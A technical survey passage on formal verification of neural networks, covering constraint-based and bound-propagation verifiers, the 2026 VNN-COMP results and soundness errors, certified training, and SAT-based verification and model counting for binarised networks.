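Constraint-based verifiers, in Albarghouthi's classification, translate the network and the negated property into a system of constraints that has a solution exactly when the network has a counterexample. The linear layers are already linear equations, but each ReLU requires a choice between two cases. Mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers, expresses the choice with a variable a that can only be 0 or 1. If a unit receives s and outputs r, and s always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the constraints are

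r ≥ 0, r ≥ s, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ s − l·(1 − a).

The encoding is exact. With a = 0, the constraint r ≤ u·a forces r to be 0, and r ≥ s then rules out positive values of s. With a = 1, the last constraint becomes r ≤ s, so r equals s, and r ≥ 0 rules out negative values of s.

In g, one ReLU receives x + 1, which is never negative for the allowed inputs, so it outputs x + 1 and needs no binary variable. The other receives x, with l = −1 and u = 1. The solver minimises the output x + 1 − r. With a = 0, r is 0 and the smallest output is 0, at x = −1. With a = 1, r equals x and the output is always 1. The minimum is therefore 0, which proves the property.

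Other constraint-based verifiers use SMT (satisfiability modulo theories), which combines a SAT-style search over cases with a solver for arithmetic. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex by extending the simplex algorithm, the classic method for linear programs, so that a ReLU's output may temporarily be wrong for its input. If a user asks for an input at which g is below −1/2, such a solver might start from x = −1 and r = 1. This gives an output of −1, but r should be ReLU(−1) = 0. Changing r to 0 raises the output to 0, and changing x to 1 instead raises it to 1, so neither repair produces a counterexample. The solver then splits the unit into its two cases and finds both impossible. The method saves time because, as Katz and colleagues found, many ReLUs never need splitting.

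### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

An abstraction-based verifier passes the whole set of allowed inputs through the network instead of searching for individual inputs. It computes a set guaranteed to contain every output. With intervals, x + 1 lies in [0, 2] and ReLU leaves that range unchanged, while ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting gives [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. The true range is [0, 1], but the computed lower bound of −1 is below −1/2, so the verifier can't prove the property and returns "unknown".

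As in the previous section, the subtraction loses the shared dependence on x. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) has an even simpler example, in which interval arithmetic gives x − x the range [−2, 2] for x in [−1, 1].

Linear relaxation keeps the dependence on x. It needs special treatment only for unstable ReLUs, meaning those that are on for some allowed inputs and off for others. In g, only ReLU(x) is unstable. The verifier encloses the bent graph of such a unit between straight lines, and the upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

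r ≤ u·(s − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, this says that ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, and therefore

g(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0.

This proves the property without considering any cases. The same line follows from the mixed-integer encoding if a may take any value between 0 and 1, because the constraints for g include r ≤ a and r ≤ x + 1 − a, and adding them gives 2r ≤ x + 1.

For the lower line the verifier has a choice, because αx stays at or below ReLU(x) for every slope α between 0 and 1. The choice affects the upper limit on g, which comes out as 2 − α. A slope of 0 gives 2, no better than intervals, but a slope of 1 gives the exact value, 1. In a network with thousands of unstable units nobody can guess the best slopes. A method called α-CROWN therefore adjusts them by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. (CROWN is the underlying method of propagating linear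 bounds.)

Some verifiers, including PyRAT, use zonotopes instead. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of symbols that range from −1 to 1, and different values can share symbols. If x is the symbol e₁, then ReLU(x) lies within 1/4 + e₁/2 + e₂/4, where the new symbol e₂ covers the relaxation error. The output is 3/4 + e₁/2 − e₂/4, which ranges from 0 to 3/2. This calculation is exact for linear layers, so zonotopes lose precision only at the activation functions.

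### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately. Interval bounds failed to prove the property for g, but they succeed after one split at x = 0. For x from −1 to 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and the output lies in [0, 1]. For x from 0 to 1, the output lies in [1 − 1, 2 − 0] = [0, 2]. Neither range goes below −1/2, so the property holds.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits, sometimes drastically. An example is the property from the first section, g(x) ≥ 1/2 for x from 0 to 1000. On a piece of width w, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1 − w, so each piece can be at most 1/2 wide and the verifier needs 2,000 pieces. A verifier that tracks linear expressions computes (x + 1) − x = 1 and needs no splits.

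A verifier can split the input range, as here, or split an unstable ReLU into its on and off cases. Splitting every unstable ReLU produces the activation patterns of the previous section, so the method is complete in principle. The order of the splits matters because fixing one unit can make many others stable. *Learning to Split* (2025) proposes choosing the next unit by reinforcement learning. NeuralSAT, another verifier, uses a technique from SAT solvers. When it finds that a combination of on and off choices is impossible, it records the conflict so that the search avoids the same combination elsewhere.

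The usual test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLU units and thus up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns. For 185 of the benchmark's 186 instances, *Out of the Shadows* (2025) reports that a zonotope-based verifier needed 1,611 subproblems on average and 133,438 at most. Adding a step that shrinks each input region to the part that might still contain a counterexample reduced the average to about 652, but each subproblem took longer, so the average time rose slightly, from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds. These trained networks required far fewer subproblems than the exponential worst case of the hardness theorems. However, ACAS Xu has only five inputs, and the theorems already suggested that networks with few inputs are easier.

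### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest round. The organisers ran thirteen tools on rented machines of equal cost. Participants and outside researchers proposed the benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of related instances, and an instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it. The track had 24 benchmarks (one of them with binarised traffic-sign networks) and 3,373 instances.

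A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and scored zero for a timeout or "unknown". The organisers checked counterexamples by running the network on them in a fixed reference program. They scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, whatever the number of instances.

α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of 2,400 points. It combines α-CROWN's bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and the β in its name refers to a way of including the on and off choices in the bound calculation. It solved 3,164 instances, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The result is no surprise, since according to Lemesle and colleagues the tool won every year from 2021 to 2024, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, also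 list it first.

The runner-up, vibecheck, is more surprising. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created this verifier in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It solved 3,108 instances and scored 2,278.6 points, well ahead of third-placed PyRAT's 1,813.6. It uses known techniques, such as zonotopes, optimised slopes and mixed-integer programming, though Wehbe and Bak think its branch-and-bound solver may be new.

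The table shows how unevenly the winner's successes are distributed.

| Benchmark | Networks | Instances solved by α,β-CROWN | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 networks, about 13,000 parameters each | 186 of 186 (100%) | 139 | 47 |
| safeNLP | sentence classifiers, about 4,000 parameters | 1,080 of 1,080 (100%) | 418 | 662 |
| VGGNet16 | one image classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 (100%) | 18 | 0 |
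| TinyImageNet | one image classifier, 3.6 million parameters | 177 of 200 (88.5%) | 139 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 | two image classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 160 of 200 (80.0%) | 127 | 33 |
| Challenging Certified Training | six convolutional image classifiers | 38 of 60 (63.3%) | 27 | 11 |
| ViT | two vision transformers, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 123 of 200 (61.5%) | 123 | 0 |

Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has become faster since 2017, when runs took from seconds to days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and the winner needed about two seconds for many of the proofs.

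The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner proved every property of VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but solved only 61.5% of the instances for transformers nearly two thousand times smaller. This is partly because some of the VGGNet16 specifications let only a single pixel change. Transformers also contain multiplications and exponentials, which are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

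SuperSimple, a minimal tool that Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a baseline, gives an idea of how much branching contributes. It searches for counterexamples with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the network's gradient towards a wrong answer, and otherwise relies on CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without branching. It solved 1,551 instances, fewer than half of the winner's total, and produced 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 of the 139 true properties. It solved 149 of 150 instances on a benchmark of malware classifiers, which suggests that some trained networks can be verified almost entirely without branching.

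### What the percentages measure

Almost a third of the regular track's instances come from safeNLP, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units. Without those instances, the winner's rate falls from 93.8% to 90.9%, so the 93.8% is not an estimate of how often verification succeeds on neural networks in general.

The people who propose benchmarks also decide how hard they are. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify. For the transformers, they also removed any image for which an attack had found a counterexample. For the certified-training benchmark, Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 properties of six networks, and 95% of the runs finished. He then chose 60 instances spread over four levels of running time, including 18 that had timed out. The same verifier settles 63.3% of the selected instances.

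Tool developers also have some influence on which benchmarks are selected. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed seven of the 24, alone or with others. Each team could also tune its tool's parameters. Some of the networks are simplified. The benchmark for YOLO, an object detector, replaces the main part of the network with a much smaller one, and the transformers have few layers and a substitute for their usual normalisation.

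Time limits also differ between benchmarks. Each safeNLP instance has 20 seconds and each CIFAR-100 instance has 100, so the percentages in the table aren't directly comparable across benchmarks. A timeout doesn't show whether the property is true or false, or how close the solver was to a proof.

These limitations mostly affect the rates. If the verifier is correct, each proof establishes a fact about one network and one set of inputs, regardless of how the instance was selected. The results also show that today's methods can handle networks of certain sizes and types, at least for specifications like these. They can't show that a property no tool settled is impossible to settle, or how well the tools would do on a network that wasn't chosen with verifiers in mind.

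### Training a network so that it can be verified

Unlike ordinary training, certified training favours the easily verified network h from the previous section over g. For each training image, it computes bounds on the network's outputs over all images within a distance ε, and adds a penalty if those bounds allow a wrong class. The network then learns weights that both classify correctly and give tight bounds.

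Researchers measure success by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness at distance ε. Ladner and colleagues report results for a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With ε = 2/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, the network's standard accuracy is 83.54% and its certified accuracy is 66.04%.

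Part of that gap is due to the verifier, which timed out after 1,000 seconds on another 6.58% of the test properties. Some or all of these may be true, so the share of images that the network classifies robustly is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For at least a tenth of the images, the network classifies the original correctly but gets some slightly changed version wrong. A wider version of the network has a higher standard accuracy, 85.37%, but a certified accuracy of only 60.28%, with 14.33% timeouts. Its robust share is therefore between 60.28% and 74.61%. Because the two ranges overlap, either network could be the more robust one.

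Robustness over larger regions reduces accuracy. For ε = 8/255, the seven-layer network has a standard accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49%. Only 1.34% of the properties timed out, so here nearly all the uncertified images are genuine failures.

### Same function, harder proof

ReLUSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, takes a network and a property and replaces stable units with unstable ones. This produces an equivalent network for which the property is harder to prove, whereas certified training aims to make properties easier to prove.

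A change to g shows why this works. On the allowed inputs from −1 to 1, the unit ReLU(x + 1) is stable and outputs x + 1. We can write the same value as

ReLU(x + 1/2) − ReLU(−x − 1/2) + 1/2,

which uses two units that both switch at x = −1/2. The rewritten network computes the same function on every allowed input, but the verifier now has to relax three units instead of one, and the errors add up. Even with the best possible slopes, the linear relaxation proves only that g ≥ −1/8, whereas for the original network it proved g ≥ 0. If the property is "g is at least −1/10", the verifier needs no split for the original and at least one for the rewritten version.

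The 2026 competition included 120 instances built with ReLUSplitter. Some used the original networks, and others used the altered ones, with a time limit three times as long. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 120, so the best tools can cope with this amount of alteration. NeuralSAT solved 90%, PyRAT 78.3% and SuperSimple 43.3%.

The difficulty of a proof thus depends on the representation (the particular weights and units) rather than on the function. A verifier that fails on one network might immediately succeed on another that computes the same function. A low success rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the function is complicated or close to violating its specification.

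### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers have bugs, and their most dangerous error is a false proof. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but when a property is proved over infinitely many inputs, the verifier usually outputs only "holds", with no proof to check. The competition's error counts include false proofs and invalid or missing counterexamples.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
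|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on a distribution-shift benchmark, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | an image-generation benchmark |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that garbled the counterexamples, so its 955 errors are less serious than they appear. NeuralSAT answered 963 safeNLP instances correctly, but the penalties for its 86 errors reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. The remaining five tools, among them PyRAT and vibecheck, had no recorded errors.

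A tool with no recorded errors may still have made some, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can reject a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, ACT reported a proof for all 200 instances, while the winner proved 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that this version may not reveal unsound verifiers. Under these rules, ACT would have earned the same full marks with a bug that made it answer "holds" every time. It may instead have an unusually good method for transformers, but it proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 properties, where the winner proved 127.

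Two benchmarks address this problem with instances whose answers the designers know, at least in part. SAT ReLU, by Edoardo Manino, uses the construction from the hardness proofs. He generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and turned each into a network with one hidden layer. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and a tool named Bright answered all 100 correctly. This is consistent with the theorems, since 100 variables is few for a modern SAT solver.

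For more natural networks, *SoundnessBench* (2024) proposes planting counterexamples during training. The network learns to give a wrong answer at a few chosen points and to be correct and robust almost everywhere else, so attacks are unlikely to find those points. The original collection has 26 models with 206 hidden counterexamples. The competition used a smaller version with 60 instances. On these, α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, produced 14 proofs, 45 counterexamples and its only error of the regular track. Vibecheck found only 39 counterexamples but made no errors and came first.

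Some "holds" results in the competition were not intended as proofs. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports "holds" if none of those it finds violates the property. Its author acknowledges that this is unsound. NNV and n2v also include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Verifiers calculate in floating point, so rounding errors can make even a correct algorithm give a wrong result. PyRAT can guard against this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the computed range always contains the exact one. According to Lemesle and colleagues, this mode works only on CPUs, not GPUs, and users can switch it off for speed.

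Katz and colleagues suggested in 2017 that verifiers could output proofs for a separate program to check. A checker can be much smaller than a verifier, so there is less code to trust. This would be particularly useful when an AI tool has written the verifier. Ladner and colleagues list making proofs mandatory as a longer-term goal for the competition. For now, a user who needs certainty has to trust the verifier's code or run several independent tools.

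### Components of language models

Most work on verifying text systems has so far concerned small parts of them. In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters uses the vector to decide, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. Each specification requires the classifier to give the same answer everywhere in a box around the vectors of several rewordings of a sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model, so the vector of an untried rewording may fall outside the box. Of the 1,080 specifications, 662 were false, even though the networks had been adversarially trained for this purpose. Some of the counterexamples may be points that don't correspond to any sentence.

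Other researchers propagate sets of inputs through the language model itself. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes to certify fairness. Its method encloses all inputs within a given distance of the original in a zonotope, propagates this set through every layer and checks whether the result intersects an unsafe set. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the same approach with CORA, a verifier that also took part in the competition.

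*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds attention scores in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. These scores determine how much one position in the text draws on another. Each score is a product of two vectors that both depend on the input, so a purely linear enclosure loses a lot of precision. The paper instead uses polynomial zonotopes, which can also represent products of the symbols. Writing out one score in full would require 768² (about 590,000) terms, but the bounds can be computed directly from the score's formula in about a second per text sample.

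The experiment on GPT-2's second layer covered five text samples, twelve attention heads and eight positions, for a total of 480 queries. With ε = 0.001, the method certified 47.9% of them, while CROWN certified only one (0.2%). CROWN did worse than plain intervals on GPT-2 but better on smaller models, so a method's ranking on small networks may not carry over to large ones.

These proofs cover attention in the first two of GPT-2's twelve layers, for tiny changes to five pieces of text. They don't cover the model's prediction of the next word, which also depends on the other ten layers, and each of those would loosen the bounds further.

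## Solver experiments on binarised networks

Verifiers for real-valued networks use floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can produce a false proof, and even a correct proof does not establish what the deployed program does. A fully binarised network avoids both problems. Every value inside it is +1 or −1, so it computes a Boolean function, which a SAT solver can reason about without rounding. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, argue that such networks are also much faster to verify, a claim that has to be tested by experiment.

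### One neuron as a counting condition

Take a neuron with five inputs, each +1 or −1, the weights +1, −1, +1, +1 and −1, and a bias of −2. It outputs +1 if

x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − x₅ − 2 ≥ 0

and −1 otherwise. An input that agrees with its weight adds 1 to the sum, and an input that disagrees subtracts 1. With a agreements, the sum is a − (5 − a) − 2 = 2a − 7, which is at least 0 exactly when a is at least 4. One input pattern has five agreements and five patterns have four, so the neuron outputs +1 for 6 of the 32 possible patterns.

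In *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017), Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues treat each neuron's calculation as a small hardware circuit. One gate per input compares the input with its weight, a counter adds up the matches, and a comparator checks the total against a threshold. The whole network is then a digital circuit, and engineers have verified such circuits with SAT solvers for decades.

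The deployed program computes the same function even if it stores +1 and −1 as single-precision floating-point numbers. That format represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly, so the order of addition could change a neuron's sum only if the neuron had more than 16 million inputs.

Trained binarised networks do contain some other numbers. Most use batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each sum by constants fixed during training. If s is the weighted sum and b the bias, the neuron computes

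z = α(s + b − μ)/σ + γ

and outputs the sign of z. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, fold all these constants into the threshold. For positive α, z is at least 0 exactly when s ≥ μ − b − σγ/α. Since s is a whole number, one can round the right-hand side up to the next whole number without changing the function.

In their example, a neuron has weights 1 and −1, with b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The threshold is about −1.27, which rounds up to −1. But x₁ − x₂ can only be −2, 0 or 2, so the neuron outputs −1 only if x₁ is −1 and x₂ is +1. The whole calculation amounts to "x₁ or not x₂". (If α is negative, the inequality reverses, and if α is 0, the output never changes.)

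Folding batch normalisation into a whole-number threshold is exact over the reals. A program that still computes batch normalisation in floating point could give a different result if the unrounded threshold lies within a rounding error of a whole number. Engineers can rule this out by deploying the folded thresholds instead of the original constants.

### From counting to clauses

SAT solvers usually take a list of clauses, so the counting condition must be written as clauses. For the five-input neuron, let Aᵢ mean that input i agrees with its weight, and let y mean that the output is +1. If y is true, at most one A is false, so every pair of A's contains a true one. This gives ten clauses of the form "not y or Aᵢ or Aⱼ". If y is false, at most three A's are true, so any four contain a false one, which gives five more clauses. These fifteen clauses define the neuron completely.

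For a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 agreements, the same method would need about 2 × 10²⁹ clauses. Narodytska and colleagues therefore use a sequential counter, which introduces a new variable r(i, j) for "at least j of the first i conditions are true" and defines it step by step:

r(i, j) ⇔ r(i − 1, j) or (Aᵢ and r(i − 1, j − 1)).

The neuron with 100 inputs now needs about 5,000 extra variables and a few clauses for each. Comparing the scores of two classes in the output layer is also a counting condition, because inputs with the same weight for both classes cancel out. The formula for a robustness query combines the clauses for all neurons with constraints on the allowed inputs and the requirement that some wrong class wins, so any satisfying assignment is a counterexample.

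### The first experiments

Narodytska and colleagues tested a network with four hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and on two harder variants. For each dataset they took 200 correctly classified images and asked whether changing every pixel by up to ε grey levels could change the predicted class. The solver had 300 seconds per image. The formulas given to the solver averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses for a network with 500 hidden neurons.

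With ε = 1 on plain digits, the SAT solver settled 180 of the 200 images, while an integer-programming solver settled 130. A third method solved the formula in two parts. It picked an output for the first layer and checked whether the remaining layers could turn it into a wrong class. If they couldn't, it excluded all first-layer outputs that failed for the same reason. This method settled 171 images but took less than half as long as the SAT solver on average.

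For digits on photographic backgrounds, the best method at each ε gave these results:

| ε (grey levels) | Settled, of 200 | Robust | Not robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191 | 138 | 53 |
| 3 | 119 | 21 | 98 |
| 5 | 116 | 4 | 112 |

Changing pixels by a single grey level could make the network misclassify 53 images, probably because the network first turns each pixel into black or white, so a tiny change can flip every pixel near the cutoff. When larger changes were allowed, the solver reached no result for more than 80 images. Even without any changes, the network classified only 70% of the test images correctly.

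Cheng and colleagues independently developed a similar encoding and used it to check a different kind of property, whether any input at all could give two classes, such as "stop" and "priority road", a high score at once. To save time, they shared work between neurons. If two neurons in a layer have the same weights for inputs 1 to 40, the circuit can count the agreements among those inputs once and use the result for both neurons. Finding the best way to share is itself NP-hard, so they used a heuristic.

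The experiments covered 13 queries, each with a limit of 90 minutes. The networks had three hidden layers of 100, 500 or 1,000 neurons, and those for German traffic signs had 2,352 binary inputs. With the plain encoding, the solver settled seven queries and ran out of memory on all four for the largest network. With sharing, it settled 12, taking just under ten minutes for each query on the largest network. However, sharing lengthened one proof from 31 to 41 minutes.

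Only two of the 12 answers were proofs, neither for the largest network. The other ten were counterexamples, which need not look like traffic signs because the search covered every pattern of input bits. The one query that neither version settled was whether two scores could both be at least 60%. Cheng and colleagues suspect that 60% is near the level at which the property changes from false to true, where solvers have the most trouble.

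### Training networks for the solver

Three years later, Jia and Rinard wrote that verification had so far scaled even worse for binarised networks than for real-valued ones. They changed both the solver and the networks.

The MiniSatCS solver keeps each neuron as a single counting constraint instead of translating it into clauses. It tracks how many of the neuron's conditions are already known to be true or false. For the five-input neuron, the solver sets y to false as soon as two A's are false. If y is true and one A is false, it sets the other four to true. On a digit classifier, this made verification more than a hundred times faster than with an unmodified SAT solver.

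Changes to the training had an even larger effect. Networks are easier to verify if many weights are zero, but an existing method for producing zeros put most of them in one large layer. Jia and Rinard compared it with their own method on a small convolutional network for recognising digits. The old method produced 81% zeros overall and the new one 84%, with almost the same accuracy (97.59% and 97.35%). In the first layer, however, the share of zeros rose from 16% to 91%. The average solving time over 40 images fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds.

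They also penalised high thresholds. If a neuron changes its output once more than 3 of 200 conditions are true, the solver can often determine the output early. With a threshold near 100, it must first determine about half the conditions. In a larger digit network, the penalty reduced the average threshold from 148 to 3.2 and the average solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.009, but accuracy fell from 98.88% to 96.97%. On CIFAR-10, the same penalty reduced accuracy from 53.91% to 38.75%.

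All the networks in these comparisons were binarised, so discreteness can't explain why some took minutes to verify and others milliseconds. Sparse weights and low thresholds made verification faster, but one drawback was lower accuracy.

### Speed and accuracy against real-valued networks

Jia and Rinard compared their results with those of Xiao and colleagues, who had trained real-valued networks of the same architectures to be easy to verify with mixed-integer programming. The small architecture has two convolutional layers and the large one has four. "Verified" means certified accuracy, as in the previous section.

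| Dataset and ε | Size | Binarised: seconds per image | Binarised: verified | Real-valued: seconds per image | Real-valued: verified | Real-valued: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 0.016 | 89.29% | 5.47 | 94.33% | 0.05% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 0.112 | 91.68% | 157.01 | 95.6% | 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 0.015 | 66.42% | 7.12 | 80.68% | 1.02% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 0.118 | 77.59% | 203.84 | 59.6% | 24.1% |
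| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 0.027 | 26.13% | 66.08 | 45.93% | 1.86% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 0.175 | 30.49% | 365.85 | 41.4% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 0.033 | 18.93% | 60.67 | 20.27% | 2.47% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 0.178 | 22.55% | 421.86 | 19.8% | 5.4% |

The binarised networks were between 338 and 2,441 times faster to verify than the real-valued ones, and none of their queries timed out. This is a big difference even allowing for different machines (Jia and Rinard took the real-valued figures from the earlier paper). Much of it comes from setting up the problem, which usually includes computing bounds for the hidden units. For the large MNIST network at ε = 0.1, the real-valued method spent almost 157 seconds on setup and only 0.27 seconds on solving. Counting only solving time, the binarised network was about a hundred times faster.

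The real-valued network had higher verified accuracy in six of the eight rows, by up to 20 percentage points, so Jia and Rinard's description of the accuracy as "comparable" in most cases is generous. In the other two rows, the real-valued verifier left many images undecided. If all of them were robust, the real-valued network would be ahead there too.

Real-valued verification has also improved since then. The seven-layer CIFAR-10 network from the previous section had more than twice the certified accuracy of the best binarised network in the table at ε = 2/255, and more than one and a half times at ε = 8/255. The architectures and training methods differ, so binarisation may account for only part of the gap.

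Jia and Rinard used exact verification to show that their usual robustness test, a gradient-based attack, could overestimate the robustness of a binarised network. After one kind of adversarial training, the attack failed on 22.79% of the CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 8/255, but the verifier showed that the network was robust on only 11.13%. The sign function is flat almost everywhere, so such attacks have to use a substitute gradient, which can point in the wrong direction. With a better substitute gradient and some training examples found by the verifier, the attack failed on 26.41% of the images and the network was verified as robust on 22.55%.

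### Why integer programming struggles with the sign function

The integer-programming solver did worst in the experiments by Narodytska and colleagues. The five-input neuron illustrates a likely reason. With 0 and 1 for false and true, and S for the number of agreements, its exact encoding is

S ≥ 4y and S ≤ 3 + 2y.

To get bounds, the solver lets y take any value between 0 and 1. With three agreements the true output is 0, but the first constraint allows y = 0.75. Errors of this kind add up over many neurons and layers.

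For a ReLU, the error of the linear relaxation is at most a quarter of the width of its input range, so it shrinks as the verifier narrows that range. A sign function jumps by its full height over any range that contains its threshold, however narrow, so in this respect discreteness makes verification harder.

Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, tighten the relaxation one layer at a time. They first look for neurons whose output is the same for every allowed input, much as other verifiers look for stable ReLUs. Then they look for pairs of neurons that can never take a certain combination of values, such as both being on. They add each of these facts as a constraint. Checking one layer is comparatively easy because the solver can ignore the earlier layers, apart from the constraints already found on their outputs.

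The experiments used nine MNIST networks with 200 to 1,100 hidden neurons, ten images per network and a one-hour time limit. In most tests, ε limited the sum of all pixel changes, where changing a pixel from black to white counts as 1. For the largest network, the basic formulation verified an average ε of up to 2.17. The additional constraints raised this to 3.88, which is less than the change needed to turn four black pixels white.

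Over 445 queries, the average time fell from 212 to 25 seconds and the average number of branches from about 9,200 to 7. Kim and Luedtke compared only integer-programming methods, so their results don't show whether these methods now beat SAT solvers. They value the approach because the same program can measure the distance between images in several ways.

### Proofs that another program can check

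A SAT solver can contain bugs even if the encoding is exact. SAT researchers have long dealt with this by making solvers output a proof that a separate program checks. However, the standard proof formats record only steps on clauses, so they can't express how a solver such as MiniSatCS handles a counting constraint.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a solver with native counting constraints and extended the proof format to match. Suppose D is true exactly when at least two of A, B and C are true, and the solver has already established that D is false. It can then record the step "not A or not C". To check this step, the checker assumes that A and C are both true. It counts two true conditions, infers that D is true, and accepts the step because this contradicts D being false. A complete proof is a list of such steps that ends in a contradiction, which shows that no counterexample exists.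 Yang and colleagues also proved the checker correct, down to its machine code.

The experiments used a benchmark of 960 robustness queries, of which 125 have no counterexample and therefore need a proof. Solving and checking each had a time limit of 500 seconds.

| Method | Solved, of 125 | Proof checked, of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clauses (CaDiCaL) | 77 | 77 |
| Weighted counting constraints (RoundingSat) | 123 | 67 |
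| Native constraints (Yang and colleagues) | 125 | 124 |

During the system's development, proof checking exposed a bug in the solver that would have been hard to find with ordinary testing. In some cases the solver reversed the meaning of a constraint's conditions but kept monitoring the old ones, which led to wrong conclusions.

According to Yang and colleagues, no fully verified proof checker existed for conventional neural network verifiers, which gave binarised networks an advantage. However, a verified checker only guarantees that a proof is correct for the formula it receives. If the program that translates the network into that formula has a bug, the checker will accept a correct proof about the wrong network.

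### Counting the counterexamples

The other 835 queries in the benchmark have at least one counterexample. A "not robust" result doesn't distinguish a network that fails on one allowed input in a billion from one that fails on half of them. With a Boolean formula, one can also count the satisfying assignments, which gives the number of allowed inputs that the network gets wrong.

Exact counting takes a lot of computation, so Yang and colleagues use an approximate method. It adds random constraints, each requiring the number of true variables in a random set to be odd (or even). Each constraint removes about half of the remaining solutions. Once few enough are left, the program lists them and doubles their number once for each constraint added. For example, if 37 solutions remain after 20 constraints, the estimate is 37 × 2²⁰, or about 39 million. With the settings in the experiment, the estimate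 has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number, which in this example means between about 22 million and 70 million.

With a 5,000-second limit, the method produced counts with checked certificates for 827 of the 960 queries. The earlier certified method, which translates everything into clauses, did so for 41. Ganak, an exact counter, finished 424, but without certificates.

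Counting gives every allowed bit pattern equal weight. If the network mostly receives realistic images, and these make up a tiny share of the allowed patterns, its failure rate in use could be much higher or lower than the rate calculated from the count.

### Compiling a network into a decision diagram

A SAT solver starts again for every query. Shi, Shih, Darwiche and Choi instead compile the whole function once into a form that makes many later queries quick to answer. One such form is a decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one input at a time and ends in "true" or "false".

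The diagram for the five-input neuron only has to remember how many disagreements it has seen, and it can stop at the second. It therefore needs just eight questions:

| Next question | No disagreement so far | One disagreement so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does input 1 agree? | 6 | – |
| Does input 2 agree? | 5 | 1 |
| Does input 3 agree? | 4 | 1 |
| Does input 4 agree? | 3 | 1 |
| Does input 5 agree? | not needed | 1 |

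The number at each question is how many ways there are to reach "true" from it. One can fill in the numbers from the bottom, since each is the sum of the numbers for the two possible answers. After four agreements the output is already settled, so both values of input 5 count. The top number is 6, which matches the count at the start of this section.

A similar pass through the diagram finds the smallest number of input flips that will change the output. Checking whether two networks are equivalent is also easy, because diagrams with the same input order and no redundant nodes are identical if they represent the same function.

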